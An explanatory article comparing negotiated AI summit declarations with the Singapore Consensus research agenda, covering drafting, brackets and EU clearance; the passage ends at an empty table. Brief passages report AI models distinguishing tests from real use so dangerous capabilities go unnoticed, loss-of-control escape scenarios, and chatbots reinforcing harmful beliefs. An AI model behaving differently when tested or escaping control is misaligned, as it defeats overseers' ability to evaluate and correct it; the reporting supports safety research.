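# AI summit statements negotiated by governments compared with AI safety research agendas drafted by scientists

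## What are summit statements and scientist-drafted research agendas?

A summit statement is a text that officials negotiate and governments endorse at an international meeting. Its title may be "declaration", "statement" or "communiqué". Governments have held four summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023, and each produced at least one such text. A research agenda lists the research problems its authors think most need work. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials met in Singapore to discuss a joint agenda for AI safety, which was published as the Singapore Consensus. A second edition followed in July 2026.

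Both kinds of document use some of the same terms, such as evaluations, safeguards and risk thresholds (levels of risk or of AI capability that call for further precautions), but they are written quite differently. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the governments write as "we", and they affirm, welcome, recognise, note and resolve. Their main concern is "frontier AI", meaning chiefly general-purpose models at least as capable as the best available at the time. They set two broad aims, a shared scientific understanding of the risks and risk-based policies in each country, and they resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. A laboratory could not plan an experiment from the declaration, which was not written for that purpose.

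In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) list problems in numbered entries over some thirty pages. The entry on audits and benchmarks (standardised tests of AI systems) is typical. They explain that benchmarks miss much of the complexity of real use, and that tests of a system's values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment's design. They then list work to do, such as building automated tests that change over time and keeping test materials secure so that developers cannot game them.

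### The summits and their texts

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom (the AI Safety Summit). The text is the Bletchley Declaration. In a press release the UK government (2023) counted 28 countries and the European Union behind it, the United States and China among them. New Zealand joined in October 2024.
- May 2024, Seoul (the AI Seoul Summit). There are three texts. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government. Annexed to it is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which deals with research cooperation between governments. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued a separate text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and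 Inclusivity* (2024). China appears in none of the three.
- February 2025, Paris (the AI Action Summit). The text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement on the Canadian prime minister's website ends with the names of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China is there. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse it.
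- February 2026, New Delhi (the AI Impact Summit). The text is the New Delhi Declaration. An Indian embassy's copy of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration names 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Fortune, in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), put the total at 88. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed it.

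The fifth summit is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028.

After Bletchley, the summit's name no longer included the word "safety", and its subject matter widened. The governments at Bletchley wrote mostly about the dangers of frontier models. The AI Impact Summit declaration has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called "chakras", and only one is the trustworthiness of AI systems. The rest are skills, access, energy, scientific uses, shared resources and economic growth. An AI summit statement is therefore not necessarily about AI safety, and the number of governments that support it is a poor guide to how much they have agreed about safety.

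Governments usually endorse these texts, which means they publicly agree to be named as supporters, although news reports often describe them as "signing". The headings over the lists of countries vary. The UK government's copy of the Bletchley text has "countries represented", the Paris list has "signatory countries" and the New Delhi list has "endorsing countries". The Seoul texts name the countries in the opening sentence instead of in a list at the end. Whatever the wording, all of these texts are non-binding instruments, written understandings that create no obligations under international law. In *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the Council of the European Union recorded its member states' clearance of the Paris text as approval of an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

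### The Singapore Consensus

The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference on 26 April 2025, with participants from 11 countries. Song and colleagues sort the research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. They include only technical research, not research on AI policy.

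For the update, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew on a second meeting, held on 18 and 19 May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunction had convinced them prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with little human oversight.

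The update is described as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". This fits the main report, which again excludes policy research. It fits the summary less well, because there Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. They clearly want policymakers to read it, and they include a note that sorts the research priorities by policy area, from cyber misuse to child safety.

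Governments have also been involved in scientist-drafted agendas. Singapore's government organised the 2026 meeting, and staff of its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state agency, were writing coordinators for both editions.

### Evidence reports

Evidence reports, which summarize what researchers already know, are closely related to research agendas. The main example in AI safety began at Bletchley, where the governments present agreed to support a report on the state of the science. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

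One finding shows how the two differ. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Readers can check that claim against the evidence. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues turn the same problem into research tasks: removing the cues that give a test away, designing tests that are harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour during testing. A reader can accept the finding and still think the money should go to other work.

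The division of labour between the evidence report and the research agenda is deliberate, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call their agenda a complement to the report. The two projects share people, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report and sits on the agenda's steering committee. Their content also overlaps, since the report's writers point out gaps in the evidence and the agenda's writers summarise a good deal of evidence.

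Governments have a formal role in the evidence report but not in the agenda. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel for the report. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe the report as "backed by 29 national governments", but this backing falls short of endorsement. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported its development.

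### Chair's summaries

The chair of a summit alone issues the chair's summary, and the other participants need not endorse it. It is easily mistaken for a summit statement because both come out of the same meeting at about the same time. The UK published *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) on 2 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley Declaration. It opens as a statement by the United Kingdom "in their capacity as Chair".

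Since nobody else had to accept the wording of its summary, the UK government could record ideas that appear nowhere in the declaration. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments by AI companies would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis. Someone proposed that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first. The UK also included points that it described as its own priorities, beyond its role as chair. The summary is therefore a better guide than the declaration to what people discussed at Bletchley, but a much worse guide to what countries such as China or Brazil agreed to.

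Even where its summary covers the declaration itself, the UK government changed the wording slightly. It wrote that the declaration "committed countries" to further collaboration on a shared scientific understanding of the risks, whereas the governments wrote in the declaration that their agenda "will focus on" building one. Anyone who quotes the summary as the declaration would attribute the firmer wording to 28 countries when only the UK used it.

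The UK issued a second chair's document the same day, *Safety Testing* (2023), which falls somewhere in between. It is a chair's statement on the outcomes of a session between leaders and companies. It lists the participants: ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, which had endorsed the declaration a day earlier, is not among them. According to the UK government, the participating governments planned to invest in public capacity for testing AI models and to work towards shared methods.

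Six months later, leaders representing the same ten countries and the European Union carried those plans into the Seoul Statement of Intent, which they issued in their own names. According to the UK government's copy, they acknowledged the chair's statement and declared a shared ambition to develop an international network for the science of AI safety.

### Two meanings of "consensus"

Diplomats and scientists both use the word "consensus", and they mean different things by it.

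Among states, consensus is a way of making decisions. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, defines it in its glossary entry *Consensus* as adoption without a vote when nobody makes a formal, explicit objection. The presiding officer judges from the discussion whether consensus is emerging, asks whether any party objects, and declares the matter decided if none does. A government that finds the text weak can let it through by saying nothing, so a text can be adopted by consensus with very little enthusiasm for it.

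A few states can also block consensus. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* describes the conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which had to adopt the treaty by consensus. Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the final text. Some states argued that the support of an overwhelming majority was enough for consensus, but the president of the conference ruled that it was not, so the conference could not adopt the treaty.

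The AI summits have been more flexible, because a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign while the others go ahead. In Paris, France still published a statement after the United States and Britain refused to sign. The lack of objection then extends only to the signatories, so readers need to check which governments are missing before calling the result an international consensus.

Among scientists, consensus means broad agreement on a claim or a priority, even if a few people dissent. Unlike diplomatic consensus, it has no definite test. Song and colleagues write that they aimed to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". It is hard to tell how broad that consensus was, because their account of the process includes no vote and no figure for the share of participants who supported a given priority. A topic that nearly everyone thought urgent could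 therefore be listed alongside one that most people merely found unobjectionable.

### Four questions for reading any such text

A document's title reveals less about the kind of agreement behind it than who drafts it, who can block it, whose names go on it, and what those names signify.

The Bletchley Declaration is a summit statement negotiated by governments. Officials draft such texts, commonly putting disputed words in square brackets until their governments approve the wording. Any government could refuse to endorse the declaration, but a refusal by the United States or China would have been a setback for the hosts, because the UK government presented it as a first agreement among "leading AI nations". Those two countries therefore probably had something close to a veto over particular phrases, whatever the formal rules. The declaration names countries and the European Union, but no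 individuals. Each name means that a government supports the whole text politically, not that it is legally bound or that its own scientists would have described the risks in the same way.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus differs on each of these points. A planning committee of eight scientists prepared a consultation draft, and conference participants commented on it over several rounds. Song and colleagues describe no procedure by which a participant or a government could stop publication. The document lists individuals, with their employers, as contributors to the process, which is a weaker endorsement than signing every recommendation. A notice explains that they speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

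That notice matters because the list includes staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office and a Dutch ministry, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It would be wrong to say that Japan or OpenAI signed the Singapore Consensus.

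## How do officials negotiate a summit statement?

The host government usually writes the first draft of a summit statement. It sends the draft to the other governments, collects their objections, and revises and recirculates the text until enough of them find it acceptable. Officials have normally settled nearly every word by the time the leaders arrive, and the main uncertainty is who will endorse the statement.

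Most of the negotiation is private. For the AI summits, the best public evidence comes from a leak and from the Council of the European Union, where the 27 member states' governments decide what the EU may endorse. The Council's papers make it possible to reconstruct the dates fairly exactly, but they contain much less about who argued for what.

### The host's draft and the first comments

Diplomats often call the first version of a text a "zero draft" and number the later ones Rev 1, Rev 2 and so on. The Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations agreement on digital technology that also covers AI, began with a zero draft. According to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, the UN missions of Sweden and Zambia released the 13-page document as the basis for negotiations between governments. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) records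 the same sequence of drafts in the 2025 negotiations on the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because a topic already in the text stays unless somebody objects, while adding one takes time and goodwill. A host can use this advantage very early. *AI Action Summit* (2024), a Council of the EU note from France to the other EU governments, describes the preparations for the Paris summit. President Emmanuel Macron had put a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, in charge. Under her, five thematic envoys worked with groups of officials, companies, academics and campaigners, who had been suggesting outcomes since June. By late November, more than two months before the summit, France had named three possible main results: a platform for open AI, work on environmental sustainability, and clearer global governance.

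All three ended up in the statement. It left out risk thresholds, although governments in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on them ready before the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked*, the article that made a late draft public, pointed out the omission. France had probably settled the matter when it chose its priorities, well before anyone began negotiating the wording.

The host sends its draft to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate on behalf of heads of government. A sherpa rarely decides alone, since lawyers and the trade, defence and justice ministries may all want to read the text. The sherpa gathers their views and replies in writing, preferably with replacement wording, because the host can insert new wording much more easily than it can act on a complaint.

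### Square brackets

When the comments conflict, the host puts the disputed words in square brackets until the negotiators agree on them. The brackets may hold a single word, a whole paragraph or several rival versions, and some drafts have brackets inside brackets.

An invented example shows how they disappear. Suppose that a host proposes this sentence as paragraph 6 of a statement:

> We will test the most capable AI models for dangerous capabilities before their release and publish the results.

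Four governments object. Country A thinks that publication would expose its companies' trade secrets. Country B finds "dangerous capabilities" alarmist and suggests "relevant risks". Country C has no legal power to test private companies' models and wants to add "where national law allows". Country D worries that testing would delay its own firms' access to new models, so it wants to remove "before their release". After the first round the host circulates this:

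> We will test the most capable AI models for [dangerous capabilities] [relevant risks] [before their release] [, where national law allows,] [and publish the results].

In the second round the host deletes the words about publication, because A will not move and nobody else would abandon the whole statement over them. It takes B's vaguer term, which supporters of testing can still read as covering dangerous capabilities. C gets its qualifier. One pair of brackets is left:

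> We will test the most capable AI models for relevant risks [before their release], where national law allows.

D still objects but also wants a stronger commitment in paragraph 9, which reads "We recognise the importance of affordable access to computing power." The host offers to change this to "We will expand affordable access to computing power" if D accepts the timing in paragraph 6. D agrees, and the last brackets are removed.

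The sentence still sounds like a promise to test models before release. However, it no longer requires anything of a government without a testing law, and each government can decide which risks are relevant. A reader of the finished statement also couldn't guess that officials accepted the firm verb in paragraph 9 in exchange for three words in paragraph 6.

### Brackets in a real AI text

The AI summit drafts now public do not show this stage. The leaked Paris draft and the Council's copies of the Paris and New Delhi texts are all clean versions without brackets, so they show the wording proposed on a given day but not who wanted something else.

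A treaty is the better source for bracketed text on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a committee on AI that negotiated a convention over ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, with the United States, Canada and Japan among the observers. In July 2023, the committee's chair prepared the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It contained both provisions that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on and the chair's own proposals, which the chair marked as such.

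By December the committee had gone through the text twice. The resulting draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is full of brackets. According to a notice on its cover, all provisions are subject to "preliminary scrutiny reservations", so even the wording outside the brackets could still change.

In the draft article on reliability, one pair of brackets affects how strongly states would be bound. The whole article is in brackets, and a shorter passage inside it has its own pair. With the shorter passage included, each state would take measures to promote reliability, safety and trust, which "could include" setting requirements. Without it, each state would take measures to ensure that adequate safety and security requirements apply, which is close to a duty. The negotiators chose to encourage states to set requirements in the finished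 convention.

A bigger dispute was over private companies. The December draft contains three options for the convention's scope:

- Under Option A, the convention would apply to any use of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever was responsible.
- Under Option B, it would apply to public authorities and to those acting for them. For private companies, each state would only undertake to "take appropriate steps".
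- Option C has the broad scope of Option A, but with extra clauses for a later chapter. States would have to take all appropriate measures over public bodies, while for companies they would address the risks "progressively".

The draft does not show who supported each option, but it became known that the United States had appealed for an exemption for private companies. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* records fears at the time that the whole effort would collapse over the exemption.

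The finished convention is close to Option B. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, states must address the risks but can choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking other measures. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reports that, in an opinion of 16 April 2024, the Assembly complained that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. The Assembly also asked states to apply the principles fully to private companies when they ratified. Two weeks later, the governments' representatives approved the draft.

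Like Country C's qualifier in the invented example, this compromise kept the obligation in the text and gave each government a say over how much it would require at home. Governments have more reason to fight over the wording of a treaty than of a summit statement because a treaty creates legal duties, so the AI summit drafts may have had far fewer brackets than this treaty draft.

### Reusing agreed language

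When officials cannot agree on new wording, they often borrow wording that their governments have already accepted elsewhere. A government that endorsed a phrase last year will struggle to explain rejecting it now, and its negotiator may not need new instructions to accept it.

The Paris statement contains a lot of borrowed material. One paragraph acknowledges earlier work by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. One of the statement's more specific promises is to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel "as outlined in the Global Digital Compact", which UN member states had adopted less than five months earlier.

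Small departures from agreed language can cause alarm. In its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), the campaign group Global Partners Digital objected to the phrase "multistakeholder cooperation" and asked for "multistakeholder approach" or "multistakeholder governance" instead. All three phrases describe arrangements in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. But the group feared that some readers would take "cooperation" to mean a more restrictive role for non-government participants, and it warned against deviating from "historically agreed language".

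The adjective "multistakeholder" also seems to have needed attention in Paris. The Élysée's published *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has a footnote to the phrase "multistakeholder dialogues": "In line with the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS)". At that summit, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, governments argued at length about who should run the internet. The footnote is absent from the version that EU member states had a few days earlier. Somebody apparently wanted to tie the word to an old settlement without renegotiating the sentence.

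Omissions from stock phrases are easy to notice. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), a late draft of the Global Digital Compact, refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" technologies, and the Paris statement uses the same three adjectives in the same order. The AI Impact Summit declaration, from New Delhi, instead refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", and neither "safe" nor "safety" appears anywhere in it, although the summit series began as the AI Safety Summit. With such a familiar phrase, the omission is unlikely to be an accident, but no public draft shows who wanted the word removed.

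### Clearance by capitals: the EU and the Paris statement

Negotiators need approval from home before they can agree to anything. In most countries this process leaves few public records. The EU is different because the European Commission, its executive, has to ask the member states before it endorses a non-binding instrument on the EU's behalf. Under arrangements that the Commission, the Council and the EU's diplomatic service made in December 2017, the member states normally authorise the Commission to negotiate and later approve the result.

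The dates for the Paris statement come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025).

- **19 November 2024.** The Commission told the Council that it intended to take part in the summit and endorse the resulting statements.
- **2 December 2024.** The Council authorised the Commission to negotiate. It did so at a meeting of employment and social policy ministers, since any group of ministers can pass the Council's routine business.
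- **14, 21 and 31 January 2025.** The Commission presented drafts to a working party of national officials who deal with telecommunications. They discussed the drafts and could send written comments.
- **4 February 2025.** The Commission submitted the final version, which took account of those comments.
- **5 February 2025.** The member states' ambassadors decided on a written procedure, meaning a vote by email.
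- **6 February 2025.** All the member states voted in favour.

In the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials gave each government until noon the next day to vote "YES or NO" on authorising the endorsement. Not all the governments replied in time, so the Council extended the deadline twice, and the vote closed at 7:09 p.m.

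Italy voted yes but attached a statement. The summit text mentioned a "major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", and Italy reserved the right to decide later whether to join because too few details were available. A government can use such a statement to record a doubt without delaying the others. A footnote in the final text released by the Élysée listed the platform's nine founding members, which included Germany, Finland and Slovenia but not Italy.

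The process took eleven weeks from the first note to the vote, though the member states had only two days with the final version. Before the Seoul summit, the procedure had to fit into about two weeks. The Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) explains that the organisers told the Commission late that they wanted documents signed, so the Commission merged the two steps. National officials saw drafts of all three Seoul texts on 8 May 2024, and the Commission submitted final versions five days later. Ministers were due to approve them on 21 May, the day the summit opened.

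Under the Seoul request, the Commission could also accept further changes without returning for approval if the host needed them to secure agreement, as long as they did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions".

Governments can approve a summit statement after the meeting. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy, met in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December 2024. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration* (2024) set a deadline of 19 December for member states to vote on the partnership's declaration.

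### Three versions of the Paris statement

Three versions of the Paris text are public: the 30 January draft Transformer obtained, the text the EU circulated on 7 February as the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the statement the Élysée released on 11 February. The body is almost identical in all three, but one sentence about governance changed in the second version and changed back in the third.

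| Version | Sentence on AI governance | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January (Transformer) | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums | None in the copy as printed |
| 7 February (Council of the EU) | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | Civilian uses of AI only |
| 11 February (Élysée) | The sentence of 30 January again | Civilian uses only; the AI platform's founding members; the link to WSIS |

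A government can take note of discussions without committing to a view of them. Mapping AI governance is slightly more ambitious, because the map has to show which bodies deal with which questions, and governments disagree about that. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, written by an Indian and a French official, describes the work behind this wording. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months and looked for points of consensus from which to draw a "cartography" of AI governance.

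Abhishek Singh and Henri Verdier, who chaired the group, issued this account in their own names. The map therefore reached the public much as a chair's summary does, outside the text that governments endorsed. It was most likely left out of that text because at least one government would not endorse a statement that mentioned it, though no public document confirms this. The omission may also have been a clerical mistake, because the old sentence returned with its grammatical error, "take notes" instead of "take note". But the published version has two footnotes that neither earlier version has, so someone was still editing it carefully.

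Because of the reversal, the EU apparently endorsed a slightly different text from the one its member states had approved. The Council of the EU described its 7 February text as having only "a minor update in the title", so the member states had presumably voted for the mapping sentence the day before. The statement that the Élysée published four days after the Council's text did not contain that sentence, and the request to the ambassadors had not included the Seoul provision for late changes. The change was small and the text was not binding, so it probably bothered nobody.

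The late drafts show that little was still open to change by the end of January. After Transformer quoted several critics who objected that the draft barely dealt with the risks of AI, the paragraph on trust and safety stayed exactly the same. All three versions also contain the same two mistakes in the phrase "though the creation of network of Observatories".

The harder bargaining had come earlier. In *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, published by the news service MLex on 4 February, Hersey (2025) reported that the language on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance had weakened over successive drafts. The UN had also become more prominent and the OECD less so. Those drafts are not public, so the changes cannot be traced line by line.

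### The silence procedure

Many international negotiations end with a silence procedure. The chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft is adopted unless someone objects in time, which is called "breaking silence". In the EU's written procedure, by contrast, governments have to approve a text explicitly.

The rule saves time in a large group, but it also makes objecting harder, because a government with mild doubts has to take responsibility for the delay. The procedure works best when the chair believes the bargaining is nearly finished.

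On 11 July 2024, the chairs of the Global Digital Compact circulated its third revision with the words "Draft Under Silence Procedure" at the top of every page. They hoped this text was final, so it had no brackets. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by the internet policy research group DNSRF, reports that some governments broke silence that month by objecting to certain passages. This reopened only those passages, but outsiders could not find out which ones they were. One government official told a mailing list that it was fair to assume silence had been broken on "most issues of importance to us". The next revision became public, unofficially, on 28 August.

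A disputed passage in the July draft of the United Nations compact would have committed governments to refrain from internet shutdowns and required any restriction on access to respect "the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination". Negotiators removed those principles in August. According to DNSRF, the new text instead required restrictions to accord with national legislation that complies with international law, which DNSRF considered a major missed opportunity. Other changes were milder, such as replacing the July wording that internet governance "must remain" global with wording that it would "continue to be" global.

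It is unclear whether any AI summit host has used a silence procedure. A threat to break silence would matter less at these summits, because the host can go ahead without the objectors, as France did in Paris.

### The New Delhi text and the final list

The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is the first public record of the New Delhi declaration, a note dated 15 January 2026 that the telecommunications working party was due to discuss a week later. By 10 February the working party had a full text, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). A covering note calls it "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but none appears to be public. On 13 February the same text went to the member states in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), for the second step of the EU procedure.

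The substance of the AI Impact Summit declaration did not change after 10 February. The published version corrects "in complimentarily with" to "in complementarity with" and "we will work to fostering" to "we will work to foster". It also adds a comma, adopts the British spelling "centred", and includes international organisations as well as countries in the heading over the list of endorsers.

The February draft already looks like the product of several rounds of objections. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages, attached to nearly every new initiative, and the governments merely "take note of" or "recognise" most of these initiatives. One would expect such repeated qualifiers if several governments had asked for reassurance, but India could also have written the text that way from the start to attract endorsers. Only a comparison with the missing earlier version could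 show which happened.

Once the wording was fixed, India sought more signatories. The February drafts list the endorsing countries only as "A", "B" and "C", so governments had to approve the text without learning from it who else would sign. On Friday 20 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The declaration came out on Saturday, a day later than expected. India's government said it had delayed the release to gather more signatories, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The list stayed open after the release, and *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), from the Indian government agency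 NeGD, announced later additions.

France had published its list more hastily. The Élysée release of 11 February 2025 has 73 numbered signatories, but Estonia appears twice. The last few entries include French research institutes, campaign groups and one company, the AI firm Hugging Face. Removing these, as well as the international organisations and the duplicate, leaves 57 countries. The United States and Britain refused to sign. All 27 EU member states are listed individually and again within the European Commission's entry. These states, nearly half of the countries on the list, had approved the text together in a single email vote five days earlier.

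## How do scientists draft a joint research agenda?

A small group of scientists drafts the research agenda, largely from agendas that other researchers have already published. They send the draft to the people invited to a meeting, and a few writers revise it in response to the comments. Unlike a summit statement, the agenda does not need any government's approval.

Each edition of the Singapore Consensus had a committee and a team of writers, and a citation may name either. For the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues formed the planning committee, and Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) coordinated the writing. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues formed the steering committee, and Casper and Mindermann (2026) were two of the three lead writers.

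### The 2025 edition

All eight members of the planning committee came from universities or academic institutes: two each from UC Berkeley, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Canadian institute Mila, and one each from MIT and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Their consultation draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other documents on research priorities. Three of these came from AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), two from government bodies (the UK's AI safety institute and the US standards agency NIST), and the rest from research groups. A problem that appeared in most of these documents was likely to be included in the Singapore Consensus regardless of who attended the meeting.

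The participants commented on the draft in writing and at the April meeting. Singapore's AI safety institute posted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* on 8 May 2025, twelve days after the meeting, so most of the text must have existed before anyone arrived. Tegmark and colleagues do not identify which passages changed in response to comments, so the participants' influence is hard to judge.

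The first drafters of a research agenda may have an even greater advantage than the host of a summit, because a participant who dislikes an entry in the agenda can only try to persuade them, whereas a government can threaten not to endorse a summit statement. In principle, objections can still affect the agenda after publication, because the organisers called it a "living document" and invited further views.

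### The 2026 edition

Singapore chose an AI summit to publicise the second meeting. Minister Josephine Teo was to share the plans in New Delhi in February, according to *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The meeting's main purpose is to update the Singapore Consensus, according to *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the event page of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

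All eight members of the earlier committee stayed on, and six people joined them:

- Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore
- Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers
- Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, who had been a writing coordinator in 2025

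The 2026 steering committee was larger than the 2025 planning committee but seems to have done less of the drafting. The planning committee produced the consultation draft in 2025, but the steering committee received a draft for comment along with the other participants. The revised text came out in July 2026, so the writers had several weeks to work on it after the May meeting, compared with twelve days in 2025.

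The first edition covered societal resilience in a short subsection at the end of its chapter on control. Casper and Mindermann's 2026 edition made it a separate area with a full chapter, which covers incident response, infrastructure for AI agents, and the monitoring of AI use across society. The first edition had treated that monitoring as part of control.

The writers also added a step in which they list recent events and attach research priorities to each. For example, they note that chatbots have been involved in suicides, sometimes by supporting vulnerable people's harmful beliefs. In response, they call for quick, wide-ranging tests before release to find risks that developers do not know about.

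### How the writers handle disagreement

Scientists drafting a research agenda can usually include both sides' proposals, whereas negotiators of a summit statement often settle a dispute by deleting words or making them vaguer. In the chapter on building safer systems, Tegmark and colleagues list ways to make precise changes to existing models and ways to build systems with mathematical guarantees of good behaviour. A researcher who thinks such guarantees are a long way off can ignore that entry. The group had no budget to divide between the entries, so including one took little away from the others. They say that they tried to include the research topics that participants suggested.

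However, a long list gives a funder little help in choosing. A participant could consider every entry worthwhile and still think half of them should wait.

Scientists can also report a disagreement openly. The 2025 section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. In it, Tegmark and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find it implausible within the next several years, some find it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The writers then use this disagreement to argue for better methods of assessing the risk. Sceptics and pessimists can both support that, since each group expects the results to prove it right.

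Definitions could also have caused disagreement. Researchers use "alignment" in several incompatible ways, and a common definition refers to an AI system's goals and values. Tegmark and colleagues point out that scientists still do not know whether today's systems have coherent goals, so in practice most alignment research is about behaviour. They include a glossary but state that it applies only to their document and that they do not claim its definitions are better than others. The second edition has a similar disclaimer. A participant could therefore accept the glossary's definition of "artificial general intelligence" (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) without having to use it elsewhere.

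Finally, leaving out policy research removes many of the questions most likely to divide the participants, such as whether governments should license powerful models. Tegmark and colleagues add that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety, so they were not claiming that policy matters less. But the line between technical and policy questions is not always clear. Both editions call for work on risk thresholds. Scientists can measure whether a model has reached a threshold, but deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political choice.

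### Areas of mutual interest

Many of the participants worked for competing companies or lived in rival countries, so the writers had to explain why these people would work together. Their explanation is that some research is an "area of mutual interest", which rivals can share with little harm to their competitive position. They compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards.

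For this idea, Tegmark and colleagues cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Bengio and Mindermann. Bucknall and colleagues give a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

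AI safety research is often harder to separate from the technology itself. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique that also improved performance. They describe four risks of cooperating with a rival:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
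- It could help the rival to catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then considered these risks in four areas where scientists or governments had proposed cooperation or already begun it.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement of Bucknall and colleagues |
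|---|---|---|---|
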